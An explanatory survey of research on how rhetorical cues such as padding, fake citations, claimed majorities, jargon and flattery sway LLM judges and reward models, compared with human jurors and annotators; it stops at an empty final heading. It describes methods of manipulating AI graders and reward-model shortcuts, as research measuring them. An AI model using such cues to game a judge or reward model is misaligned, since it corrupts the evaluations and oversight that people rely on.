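# Which rhetorical tactics sway LLM judges, and how human judges compare

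## How researchers measure whether a judge has been swayed

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to score an answer or to choose between two answers or arguments. People did this work before LLMs and still do much of it. Teachers mark essays, annotators compare chatbot replies for AI companies, and jurors and court judges decide between two sides. Human and LLM judges both see the merits of a case together with features of its presentation, such as an answer's length, a book it cites, or an angry tone. Researchers call such a feature a cue when they add it on purpose to see whether the verdict changes. Sway is a change in verdict or score caused by a cue that has no bearing on the merits.

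Sway is hard to measure because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, and because some cues carry relevant information. Computer scientists and psychologists also developed their methods separately. Computer scientists send a model the same prompt twice, while psychologists compare groups of volunteers, so it takes care to relate their results.

### What an LLM judge does, and where

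Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as one line:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to judge, C is the context (usually a prompt with the criteria), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the language model and E is the evaluation it produces. Because the model receives the instruction, question and answer as a single input, anything in that input can in principle change the evaluation.

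In single scoring, the judge reads one answer and rates it, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or sometimes may call a tie. Most tests of sway use pairs because Gu and colleagues report that LLM judges agree with people more closely in pairwise comparisons than in scores, and Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, add that a score given without a reference answer shifts easily with context.

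Developers use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks and to train models, which learn to produce whatever the judge prefers. The training signal often comes from a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Universities could also use automatic graders. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) cite a study of exams from leading US law schools in which language models' grades correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93. They also note that some judges and arbitrators already use ordinary commercial models.

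The use of AI in formal legal decisions is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties opt in and check how the system has interpreted their submissions. A human arbitrator then revises or confirms the outcome before issuing the award.

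Another use of judges, scalable oversight, is largely a research programme. It covers methods by which a weaker judge can supervise a model that is more capable or better informed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes from Bowman and colleagues, has people supervising systems that may outperform them at most of the skills the task requires. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Sway matters a good deal here because a judge who cannot redo the work has to rely on how someone else presents it.

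### Adding one cue and asking again

Ye and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Justice or Prejudice?* as part of their benchmark, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). The test works like a controlled experiment on a single verdict.

The tester starts with answers of known quality. In one item from the CALM benchmark, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The question asks for the price of the pen. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, was told to write two correct answers, a better one that works out the price in orderly sentences and a worse one in rambling slang, so the tester knows which should win. Another part of the benchmark uses pairs from public collections of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, and the collection's labels determine which answer counts as better.

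The tester then asks the judge for a verdict, records it, and adds the cue. For the pen item, GPT-4-Turbo might pad the worse answer with redundant phrases that add no information. The judge then gives a second verdict on the altered pair. If it switches to the padded answer, the padding is the suspected cause, since nothing else was supposed to change.

The tester also sends the original prompt again, without any cue, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness and may change their answer to an identical question.

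CALM applies this scheme to twelve kinds of bias and six models from 2024. Some cues, such as padding or an emotional tone, require rewriting the answer. Others come from a template, such as a sentence at the end of the prompt claiming that 90% of people prefer Assistant B. Three of the biases, including a judge's tendency to give its own answers higher marks, need a different procedure. Ye and colleagues count the absence of human raters as an advantage. It keeps the test cheap and repeatable, but it also means that the benchmark cannot show how people would have reacted to the same cue.

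The current form of the test is a rerun from October 2026, reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). The researchers tested seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, for nine of CALM's twelve biases. They gave the same prompts to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts, and 972 original prompts twice. The researchers instructed every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, so any sway from those features occurred despite a warning.

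The rerun by Lukassen and colleagues also fixed some faults in CALM's released data. The better answer always came first, so a judge that simply favored the first answer would look accurate. The researchers shuffled the order. Most of the fake citations seemed to belong to other questions, so they generated new ones, including a remark about a bird leaving its nest, attributed to Nelson Mandela in 1994.

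### From changed verdicts to a number

For n altered prompts, let yᵢ be the judge's first verdict on the original of prompt i, y′ᵢ its verdict when the original goes out a second time, and ŷᵢ its verdict once the cue is in. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. CALM defines two rates:

Robustness rate: RR = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Consistency rate: CR = (1/n) Σ 1[y′ᵢ = yᵢ]

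Researchers can measure sway by comparing how often a judge keeps its verdict after a cue is added with how often it keeps its verdict when the same question is simply repeated. Both rates are needed because a judge can change its verdict without any cue. In CALM's results, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.5% of its verdicts when a note gave one assistant a social identity, such as female or refugee. It kept 85.6% on the same kind of question when nothing had been changed, so most of the changed verdicts may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than sway.

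Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the one from the other and call the result the excess:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

In a hypothetical test, a judge compares 200 pairs of answers. The tester sends the same 200 prompts again, and 12 verdicts change, so the consistency rate (CR) is 188/200 = 0.94. The tester then adds a fake citation to one answer in each pair, and 42 verdicts differ from the first round, so the robustness rate (RR) is 158/200 = 0.79. The difference between the two rates is 0.94 − 0.79 = 0.15. Chance would have produced about 12 of the 42 changed verdicts, and the citation accounts for the other 30.

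The cue actually accounts for slightly more than 30 flipped verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, one that both the cue and chance flip ends up where it started, so neither flip is counted. If cue and chance act independently, and q is the true share of verdicts that the cue flips, then the plain excess is E = q(2CR − 1). In the example, q is 0.15/0.88, or about 0.17, which makes 34 verdicts instead of 30. Lukassen and colleagues still report the plain excess. Independence is doubtful, since chance and the cue probably both flip the close calls, and the plain excess can only understate the sway. For judges that almost never contradict themselves, the two figures are nearly equal.

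The subtraction changes how judges compare, because typed decision models hardly ever vary on a repeated prompt, while text-writing judges vary more often. The median typed decision model beats the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when ranked by the robustness rate alone, but in three when ranked by the excess.

Researchers set the size of excess that counts as bias by convention. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.05, meaning that the judge reacts wrongly to at least five prompts in a hundred beyond chance. Among 88 pairings of a typed decision model with a test, 81 showed a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met this threshold. When a judge is very consistent, even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant, so significance alone is weak evidence of practical harm.

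Counting changed verdicts can also miss shifts in a judge's probabilities. In four of the tests, the median typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts without changing the verdict. This is harmless when the judge is only ranking two answers, but if a developer uses the probability as a reward in training, the cue has changed the reward.

### Why the place of the cue matters

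The excess includes verdicts that changed in either direction, and whether those changes do harm depends on which answer carries the cue. Some judges choose an answer more often when it carries a given cue, while others choose it less often.

| | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rewards the cue | More errors | Same or fewer errors |
| Judge punishes the cue | Same or fewer errors | More errors |

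A benchmark that adds a rhetorical cue only to the worse answer can detect judges that favor the cue but will miss those that dislike it. On the pen item and others like it, most judges choose the better answer well over 90% of the time before any cue is added. Adding a feature the judge dislikes to the worse answer can therefore change almost no verdicts, and the judge appears immune. Adding the same feature to the better answer can reveal the dislike. CALM put its padding on the worse answer, and its worked examples do the same with citations and claimed majorities. Lukassen and colleagues tested citations and padding on both sides. A fake citation raised the accuracy of the median typed decision model from 66% to 81% when it was on the worse answer, and cut it to 41% when it was on the better one. Accuracy rose in the first case because the model avoided the answer with the citation, which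 happened to be the worse one.

### Variants of the test

Some researchers swap cues between the two answers instead of adding one. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels one answer as human-written and the other as of unknown origin, then swaps the labels and reports the share of verdicts that flip. This is efficient, but without an unlabeled run it cannot distinguish a preference for "human" from a bias against "unknown". *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses similar cues and also checks whether the judge's written explanation mentions them. Often the verdict changed but the explanation did not mention the cue, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor substitute for running the experiment.

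In single scoring, the judge sees only one answer, so researchers check whether its score changes. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) inserts persuasive language into solutions to math problems. The grader should assess only correctness, so a fair one would give the same score with and without the rhetoric.

Scores may rise, however, because the judge has become more lenient towards all answers or because it has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), on judges that assess answers about images, separates the two with signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception. The theory's usual measure of discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the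 normal curve. For example, a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2.1. If persuasive explanations raise those shares to 97% and 40%, d′ is still about 2.1, so the judge has become more lenient but can tell right from wrong as well as before. If they raise only the share of wrong answers accepted, to 40%, d′ falls to about 1.5, and making the judge stricter would not restore its ability to tell right from wrong.

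### How researchers measure sway in people

People may remember a prompt they have already seen, so psychologists randomly assign each person to see only one version, either with the cue or without it. They then compare the two groups' averages.

Researchers usually study legal decisions with mock-jury experiments, in which participants read or watch a trial and give a verdict that has no legal effect. In the first study in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021), 218 Americans eligible for jury service read that a defendant was guilty of murder and that they had to choose between death and life in prison. A psychologist testified that the man would probably be violent again. The experimenters independently varied the quality of the evidence and the psychologist's likeability. Evidence quality covered eight attributes, including whether the psychologist had interviewed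 the defendant for 15 hours or 30 minutes and whether the psychologist was a specialist. To vary likeability, they made the psychologist either humble and friendly or condescending and quick to call a question redundant. Participants then rated the expert's credibility and the value and weight of the testimony from 0 to 100, and chose a sentence.

This kind of design, which pairs every level of one factor with every level of the other, measures the effect of the cue alongside the effect of the merits. The choice of outcome also matters, because ratings can suggest more sway than decisions show. Across their two studies, Younan and Martire found that dislikeable experts were rated less persuasive, but their dislikeability did not reliably affect sentencing decisions.

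Real trials have no known correct verdict against which researchers can check a juror's decision. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) therefore created a mock trial with two opposing experts, one with sound research and one with flawed research, and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the sound research. All participants heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weaker research. The participants gave verdicts alone and then deliberated as juries.

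Both studies are based on the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It holds that a message can persuade by two routes. People on the central route scrutinise the content, here the quality of the expert's research, while people on the peripheral route rely on other cues, such as the expert's manner, credentials or fee. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the theory as holding that the route depends on motivation and ability, which depend on factors such as personal relevance and prior knowledge. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes the peripheral route as the human default, because it takes less effort. A rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, allows both kinds of processing at once.

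The theory predicts that difficult language will push jurors towards peripheral signs, and that people who enjoy thinking hard, whom psychologists describe as high in "need for cognition", will resist those signs better. Both predictions can be tested. The theory explains human behaviour by effort and motivation, so its terms need care when applied to language models. A language model that reacts to a citation is not necessarily saving effort. Peripheral signs can also be relevant. Courts instruct jurors to consider an expert's credentials, for example, and someone who cannot assess the research may be quite right to rely on them.

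Mock juries have well-known weaknesses. *Intimate partner rape*, a study of jurors' attitudes and verdicts, calls simulation by far the most popular method of jury research because it gives the experimenter control, but acknowledges that fictional cases and student samples limit how far the findings apply to real courts. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* notes that the law in England and Wales largely prohibits research with real jurors, and its own participants knew that their verdicts would not affect a real defendant. Many studies also leave out deliberation; a systematic review, *Mock Jurors’ Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, found no study in its field that required it. Some of these weaknesses may matter less than they seem. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites work in which students and other adults reached similar verdicts,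 and in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds while deliberating.

Annotators and ordinary users leave a different sort of evidence, namely large numbers of votes between pairs of answers. Here researchers usually add no cue. They take the answers as they come and fit a regression, for example:

log odds that A wins = β₀ + β₁(extra length of A) + β₂(extra citations in A) + …

If the citation coefficient β₂ were 0.3, each additional citation would multiply the odds of winning by about 1.35, with the other listed features held constant. The method uses many real preferences, but its weakness is that the features are not randomly assigned. Longer answers may win because of their length or because they contain more, and the regression can separate these explanations only if it includes a good measure of content.

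### Comparing the two kinds of judge

Findings about jurors' verdicts do not carry over to annotators' votes, or the reverse, because the tasks differ. A juror decides a single question from conflicting evidence, under a legal standard of proof and legal rules about what may count. An annotator picks the more satisfactory of two texts, often with no rule about what makes a text satisfactory. A warm tone should play no part in a finding of guilt, but it may be part of what makes a reply to a worried patient good. Lukassen and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that tone and style may be part of a text's merits when the judge stands in for a reader's perception.

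The excess counts every flip beyond chance, whichever way it goes, whereas a comparison of two groups of jurors measures only the net change. If a cue turned ten jurors towards conviction and ten others away from it, the group averages would not move, but the same reactions in an LLM judge would count as twenty changed verdicts. Comparing a model's excess with the difference between groups of people can therefore make the model look more easily swayed than people when it is not. It is fairer to compare the difference between groups with the net change in the share of the model's verdicts for the answer that carries the cue, which Lukassen and colleagues also report.

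Studies that give people and models the same items deserve the most weight, partly because tests on models alone cannot show whether a judge was swayed by an answer's tone or was responding to a change in its quality. When Lukassen and colleagues gave answers an emotional tone, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether LLM judges changed their verdicts. Some rewrites flipped almost every judge and others almost none. The rewrites that flipped almost every judge may have also made the answers worse, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts. The researchers say that only human judgments of the same items could show whether this happened.

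Few studies meet this standard, and even those make compromises. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the precedent favoured conviction. Posner and Saran used regressions to compare how each factor affected GPT-4o, the judges and the students. The model's materials were nearly identical to those the humans received, but the trial judgment was about 229,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads) and GPT-4o could take in only 128,000, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent.

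The samples also differed. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, an average of fewer than eight per version. The model's 100 verdicts came from running each version with 25 random seeds, settings that fix the chance element in its output. Posner and Saran warn that the spread among these verdicts measures the stability of one model, whereas the spread among the judges reflects 31 different lives and careers. The federal judges treated the sympathetic defendant more leniently, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so the experiment was needed to reveal the cue with people too, as it was with the model.

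## Three views of how LLM judges compare with people

Some researchers conclude that LLM judges are easier to sway than people, others that they share human weaknesses, and others that different things sway them. Each view includes an account of how a model learns to judge, which leads to predictions about untested cues. Few of these researchers set out to defend a general position, and some of their results support more than one view.

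### LLM judges are easier to sway

The case for this view begins with the way developers train models on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here s is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The votes do not record why an annotator chose an answer. If the chosen answers tend to contain more lists or technical terms, the model can predict the votes better by rewarding them. Researchers call this a shortcut, because the feature often accompanies a good answer but does not make it good.

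A shortcut can make the model's preference more extreme than the human preference it was learned from. Suppose annotators choose the answer with a list 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The reward model matches this rate if a list adds about 0.41 to the score, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. But it then scores the answer with the list higher every time, while a majority of three annotators voting independently would choose that answer only about 65% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reward models often rely on such features more than people do.

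People also have defences that most LLM judges lack. They can open a cited source, ask a colleague, or remember an earlier occasion when someone misled them. Psychologists call the habit of monitoring other people's reliability and motives epistemic vigilance. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study in which people found research less credible after learning that it had private funding. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang and colleagues suppose that human evaluators may have learned to discount persuasive tactics, and suggest that LLMs may have no robust way to filter them out.

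A model may have the knowledge it needs to reject a cue and still not use it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when it should have been three to four points wide. All six models nearly always spotted the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. When they had to weigh it against the other sources, impossible statistics gave a source much of the extra influence that valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley add, citing earlier research, that precision stops impressing people once they can see that it is impossible.

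### LLM judges share human weaknesses

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and developers then adjust it using people's votes on responses. On this view, both stages pass on human habits of judgment. Writers who cite a source have usually taken some care, and people often respond warmly to praise. A model that has learned these patterns may respond to citations and praise much as people do.

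*Can You Trick the Grader?* also contains a version of this argument. A student who mentions the effort behind a solution appeals to reciprocity, the social norm of returning a favor. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to human conversation may reproduce this norm by giving a higher mark. A plea about difficult circumstances may earn leniency for the same reason. The weakness would then be copied from people, even if the model lacks their defences against it.

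Models could also learn weaknesses from human votes. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators tended to choose answers with lists, so the models may have learned their preference for lists from people. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models trained on human preferences may also have learned to favor the appearance of rigor. They cite experiments in which meaningless equations made non-experts think better of a piece of research, and irrelevant neuroscience made flawed explanations more convincing.

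*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) supports this view. It tests LLM jurors on JuryBench, a benchmark of simulated criminal trials, and concludes that they show many of the tendencies found in human juries, such as leniency towards defendants from a similar background. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wu told each model to play a juror with a particular background and politics, and a model can reproduce what people have written about jurors without having the same weaknesses when it judges as itself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. People and models both rated how plausible statements were, and LLM-written arguments for and against the statements shifted their ratings in similar ways.

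In its strongest form, this view implies that a given cue should sway models and people by similar amounts, and should sway both most when the merits are hard to assess. Remedies that help people, such as hearing the other side, should help models too.

### Different things sway LLM judges

Human writing records the reasons people give, which may differ from the reasons they act on. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that had swayed them, so Posner and Saran doubt that training a model on published opinions would teach it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o, which had no such training, followed precedent and disregarded sympathy. Legal scholars call this formalism, which means deciding by legal rules and materials alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and personal preference. If models learn mainly from the formalist reasons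 that judges publish, they may apply rules more literally than judges do.

In the same experiment, law students who decided the case were also formalists, so the contrast may reflect professional experience as much as any difference between people and LLMs.

Training can also give models dispositions that human judges lack. For example, developers train models to reject misinformation and harmful claims. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, conclude that models confuse agreement with quality, rating a bare assertion they accept above a well-made argument against it. Such a judge can be very hard to persuade, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument.

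Cues meant to make an answer more appealing may also count against it with LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that LLM judges of 2026 tend to avoid answers with padding or invented citations. They point out that a fake citation may make an answer seem authoritative or doubtful, and that padding may make it seem thorough or long-winded. Because companies do not publish their training data, they cannot say which part of training produced these reactions.

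Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found a further sign that models have their own pattern of judgment. Eight LLMs read the same posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The models judged which replies would succeed, and they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. Part of this gap may arise because whether a person changes their mind depends on a history that the post does not contain.

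### A wrong answer with an invented citation

Lukassen and colleagues illustrate the citation test with a question about decimals. One answer correctly gives 3.8 as larger than 3.11. The other gives 3.11 as larger and includes an invented reference to page 143 of a book on algorithms for computational mathematics. The three views lead to different expectations about the effect of adding this citation.

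| View | LLM judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges are easier to sway | Picks the wrong answer much more often | Picks it slightly more often |
| LLM judges share human weaknesses | Picks the wrong answer more often | Picks it more often, by about as much |
| Different things sway LLM judges | Picks the wrong answer no more often, or less often | Picks it more often |

If LLM judges are easier to sway than people because they cannot check sources, the gap should depend on who can look them up. A person can search for a cited book and fail to find it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared human and LLM preferences in two collections of scientific answers. In both, the human annotators could open the cited sources and the LLM judges could not, so the comparison partly measures the difference in tools. Taking search away from the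 people, or giving it to the models, should narrow the gap. If a gap remained when both had the same tools, it would point to shortcuts the models learned in training.

If LLM judges share human weaknesses, the difficulty of the question should matter more than access. Anyone who understands decimals can ignore the book, so the citation should sway few LLM or human judges here. It should sway more of both when the question is about a rare disease or an obscure tax rule.

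If different things sway LLM judges, a model may reject the wrong answer, despite its citation, for either of two reasons. What the model learned about decimals may outweigh any citation, or it may count the citation against the answer. Moving the citation to the right answer shows which reason applies, because only a model that counts citations against answers will then make more mistakes. A model whose learning outweighs any citation will stay wrong when it has learned something false, even if a genuine citation supports the right answer.

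### Where the views disagree

The views are partly compatible. A model could inherit the human preference for citations in a stronger form, making it both similar to people and easier to sway. Four questions help to distinguish the views.

One test of these views is whether models' judgments shift more than people's on the same items. If models are easier to sway, their judgments should shift more. If they merely share human weaknesses, the shifts should be about the same size. If different things sway models and people, which group shifts more will depend on the cue, and an average across cues will mostly reflect which cues the researchers chose. For example, people could look more robust on a benchmark full of invented statistics, and models on one full of sympathetic defendants. A fair test also has to give both kinds of judge the same instructions and the same chance to check facts.

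Models and people may be swayed by the same amount but in different directions or on different items. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure both skew, which is how often a judge prefers the version of an answer in which a cue has been strengthened, and the miscalibration rate, which is how often a model's preference differs from the majority preference of human judges on the same pair. If a model and a human majority each prefer the padded version in 50 of 100 pairs, their skew is identical, but the miscalibration rate could be anywhere from 0%, if they prefer it in the same 50 pairs, to 100%, if they prefer it in opposite ones. Shared weaknesses should produce similar skew and low miscalibration. Similar skew with high miscalibration would suggest that padding sways the two for different reasons, or that one of them is choosing almost at random.

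The available evidence is mixed. On ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. People also responded to confident wording and to material not covered in the original post, whereas models favored replies that stayed close to the post. The strongest cues, length and links, therefore fit the view that people and models share weaknesses, but the finer cues suggest that their weaknesses differ.

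The views also differ on whether newer models should be harder to sway. If models are easy to sway because they cannot check anything, better reasoning and access to search should help. If the cause is a shortcut in the preference data, a more capable model trained on the same data may learn the shortcut just as well. If models share human weaknesses, they should become more like people as they improve, and keep some of people's susceptibility. And if models are swayed by different things than people are, each new round of training may weaken one reaction and create or reverse another.

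Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether larger or newer models are harder to sway, partly because some compare models by size and others by age. *Can You Trick the Grader?* reports that larger models were not much safer, while *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges penalize padding, which one of the 2024 judges rewarded.

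The remaining question is whether a tactic still sways the judge after an opponent replies. Researchers study this with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, right or wrong. In the decimals example, an opponent could point out that the book does not exist and explain why 3.8 is larger. If the judge was easy to sway only because it lacked this information, the reply should correct its mistake. If the judge responds to the appearance of rigor, it may favor whichever side looks more rigorous. A judge with human weaknesses should benefit from the reply about as much as a person does, and a judge that holds to its trained beliefs should hardly change its view in either direction.

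Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate made people more accurate, but consultancy did not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that people became more accurate with debate, and slightly less accurate with consultancy. Most of the weaker LLM judges that Carro and colleagues tested did not improve comparably with debate, and some became less accurate. This counts against the view that models simply share human weaknesses. However, some of the models were far more accurate than the people before the debate, so an opponent had fewer mistakes to correct.

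## Length, padding and technical language

In 2023 and 2024, several teams found that LLM judges favored the longer of two answers. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 tended to pick longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, and reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not make them more helpful. But longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them shows that a judge was swayed only when the extra text is padding that adds no information.

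### The early finding and its corrections

Much of the early work used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model. Wordier models won more often, so researchers corrected the scores for length. One correction, the length-controlled win rate, uses a regression to predict the winner partly from the difference in length, then removes the length term. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of about the same length.

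They also tried to find out what the judge was rewarding. In their model, the quality that a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the conditional entropy of the answer, or how unpredictable its text is given the question. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but leaves its information mass almost unchanged, because the repeated text is predictable.

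GPT-4 then compared its ordinary answers with altered ones. The ordinary answers usually beat the same answers pasted three times in a row, as well as answers full of broad, unrelated details. They lost to answers written in response to a request for full detail, but beat concise ones. So even in 2024, GPT-4 favored detail but not crude padding. The experiment cannot show whether readers wanted that detail. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose a long answer where people preferred a concise one.

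### Five features, rewritten one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on five features of chatbot prose: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed in that feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing and called for specific answers.

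GPT-4o first rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, for instance by making the answer longer, and then rewrote the result to weaken the feature. The judge compared only these two versions. Any quirks that GPT-4o introduces when rewriting should therefore appear in both, which leaves the feature as the main difference.

Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. The voters were paid participants recruited online for four of the features, but three members of the research team voted on vagueness because the questions required expertise. The vagueness result is less independent than the others, since those voters knew what the study was about.

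Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs. The two reported measures are skew (how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature) and miscalibration rate (how often the judge disagrees with the human majority).

A good judge need not have a skew of 50%. If people dislike jargon, for example, a judge that stands in for them should have a low skew for jargon. The table compares the average reward model with people.

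| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Lower than people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and favored flattery much more than people did.

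Reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 34%. This supports the view that models are easier to sway than people, but the rewriting did not always produce pure padding. In one example, the short answer states that exercise reduces stress, and the longer version mentions at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and lower cortisol levels. A judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to the added facts or to the technical terms.

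Second, people often disagreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The score for length was 71.9%. If u is the share of unanimous votes, then u + (1 − u) × 2/3 = 0.719, so only about one pair in six had a unanimous verdict, compared with more than half for vagueness. When a model contradicts a two-to-one majority on length, it agrees with the third voter unless that voter called a tie, so some of its miscalibration reflects ordinary differences in taste.

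The models chose the technical version of an answer 47.5% of the time, which looks neutral, but people chose it only about one time in five. The models' fault was therefore that they didn't penalize jargon as people did. If models and people had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the pairs. They actually disagreed on slightly more than half, so there was no visible connection between which technical answers the models chose and which ones people liked.

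The test for vagueness, unlike the test for length, kept the two answers at roughly the same length. GPT-4o made one of them touch on many aspects of the topic without explaining any. For a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, the specific answer discusses particular kinds of model and how to train them, while the vague answer covers objectives, data, methods, applications and challenges in general terms. Reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, which suggests that they give more weight to the topics an answer mentions than to what it says about each.

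Reward models and people agreed most closely on structure, with both choosing the more structured answer in about nine pairs out of ten. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found less agreement in a smaller comparison. Two annotators chose a formatted answer over plain prose with the same content 57% of the time on average, while four of five LLM judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The comparison covers only 30 pairs, but it suggests that people's preference for structure depends on the question and the kind of formatting.

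### What the training data explains

All four reward models learned from Skywork, a collection of human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it to see whether the annotators' choices could explain the models' preferences. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

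Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how the features correlated with verdicts on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human votes and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The difference in sign matters more than this ratio, because it shows that people tended slightly to reject responses with these features, while the models tended to choose them.

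Both averages come from the rewritten pairs, so they show that models and people differ but not that the training data caused the difference. The training data is a more plausible explanation for some features than for others. Annotators slightly favored jargon in the training data, and the models were also more tolerant of jargon than the people who judged the rewritten pairs. For length, however, the training votes showed about the same correlation as the votes on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. A simple count of the training votes therefore does not obviously explain why a reward model would prefer length. The preference may come from the language model underlying the reward model, or from combinations of features that a simple count does not capture.

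These preferences weakened after the models were retrained on pairs in which the padded or technical answer loses, so training data can change them. To show that the original votes caused the preferences, researchers would need to train one model on those votes and another on the same votes with the imbalance removed. If the second model had no preference for jargon or lists, the votes would be the likely cause.

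### Judges that punish padding

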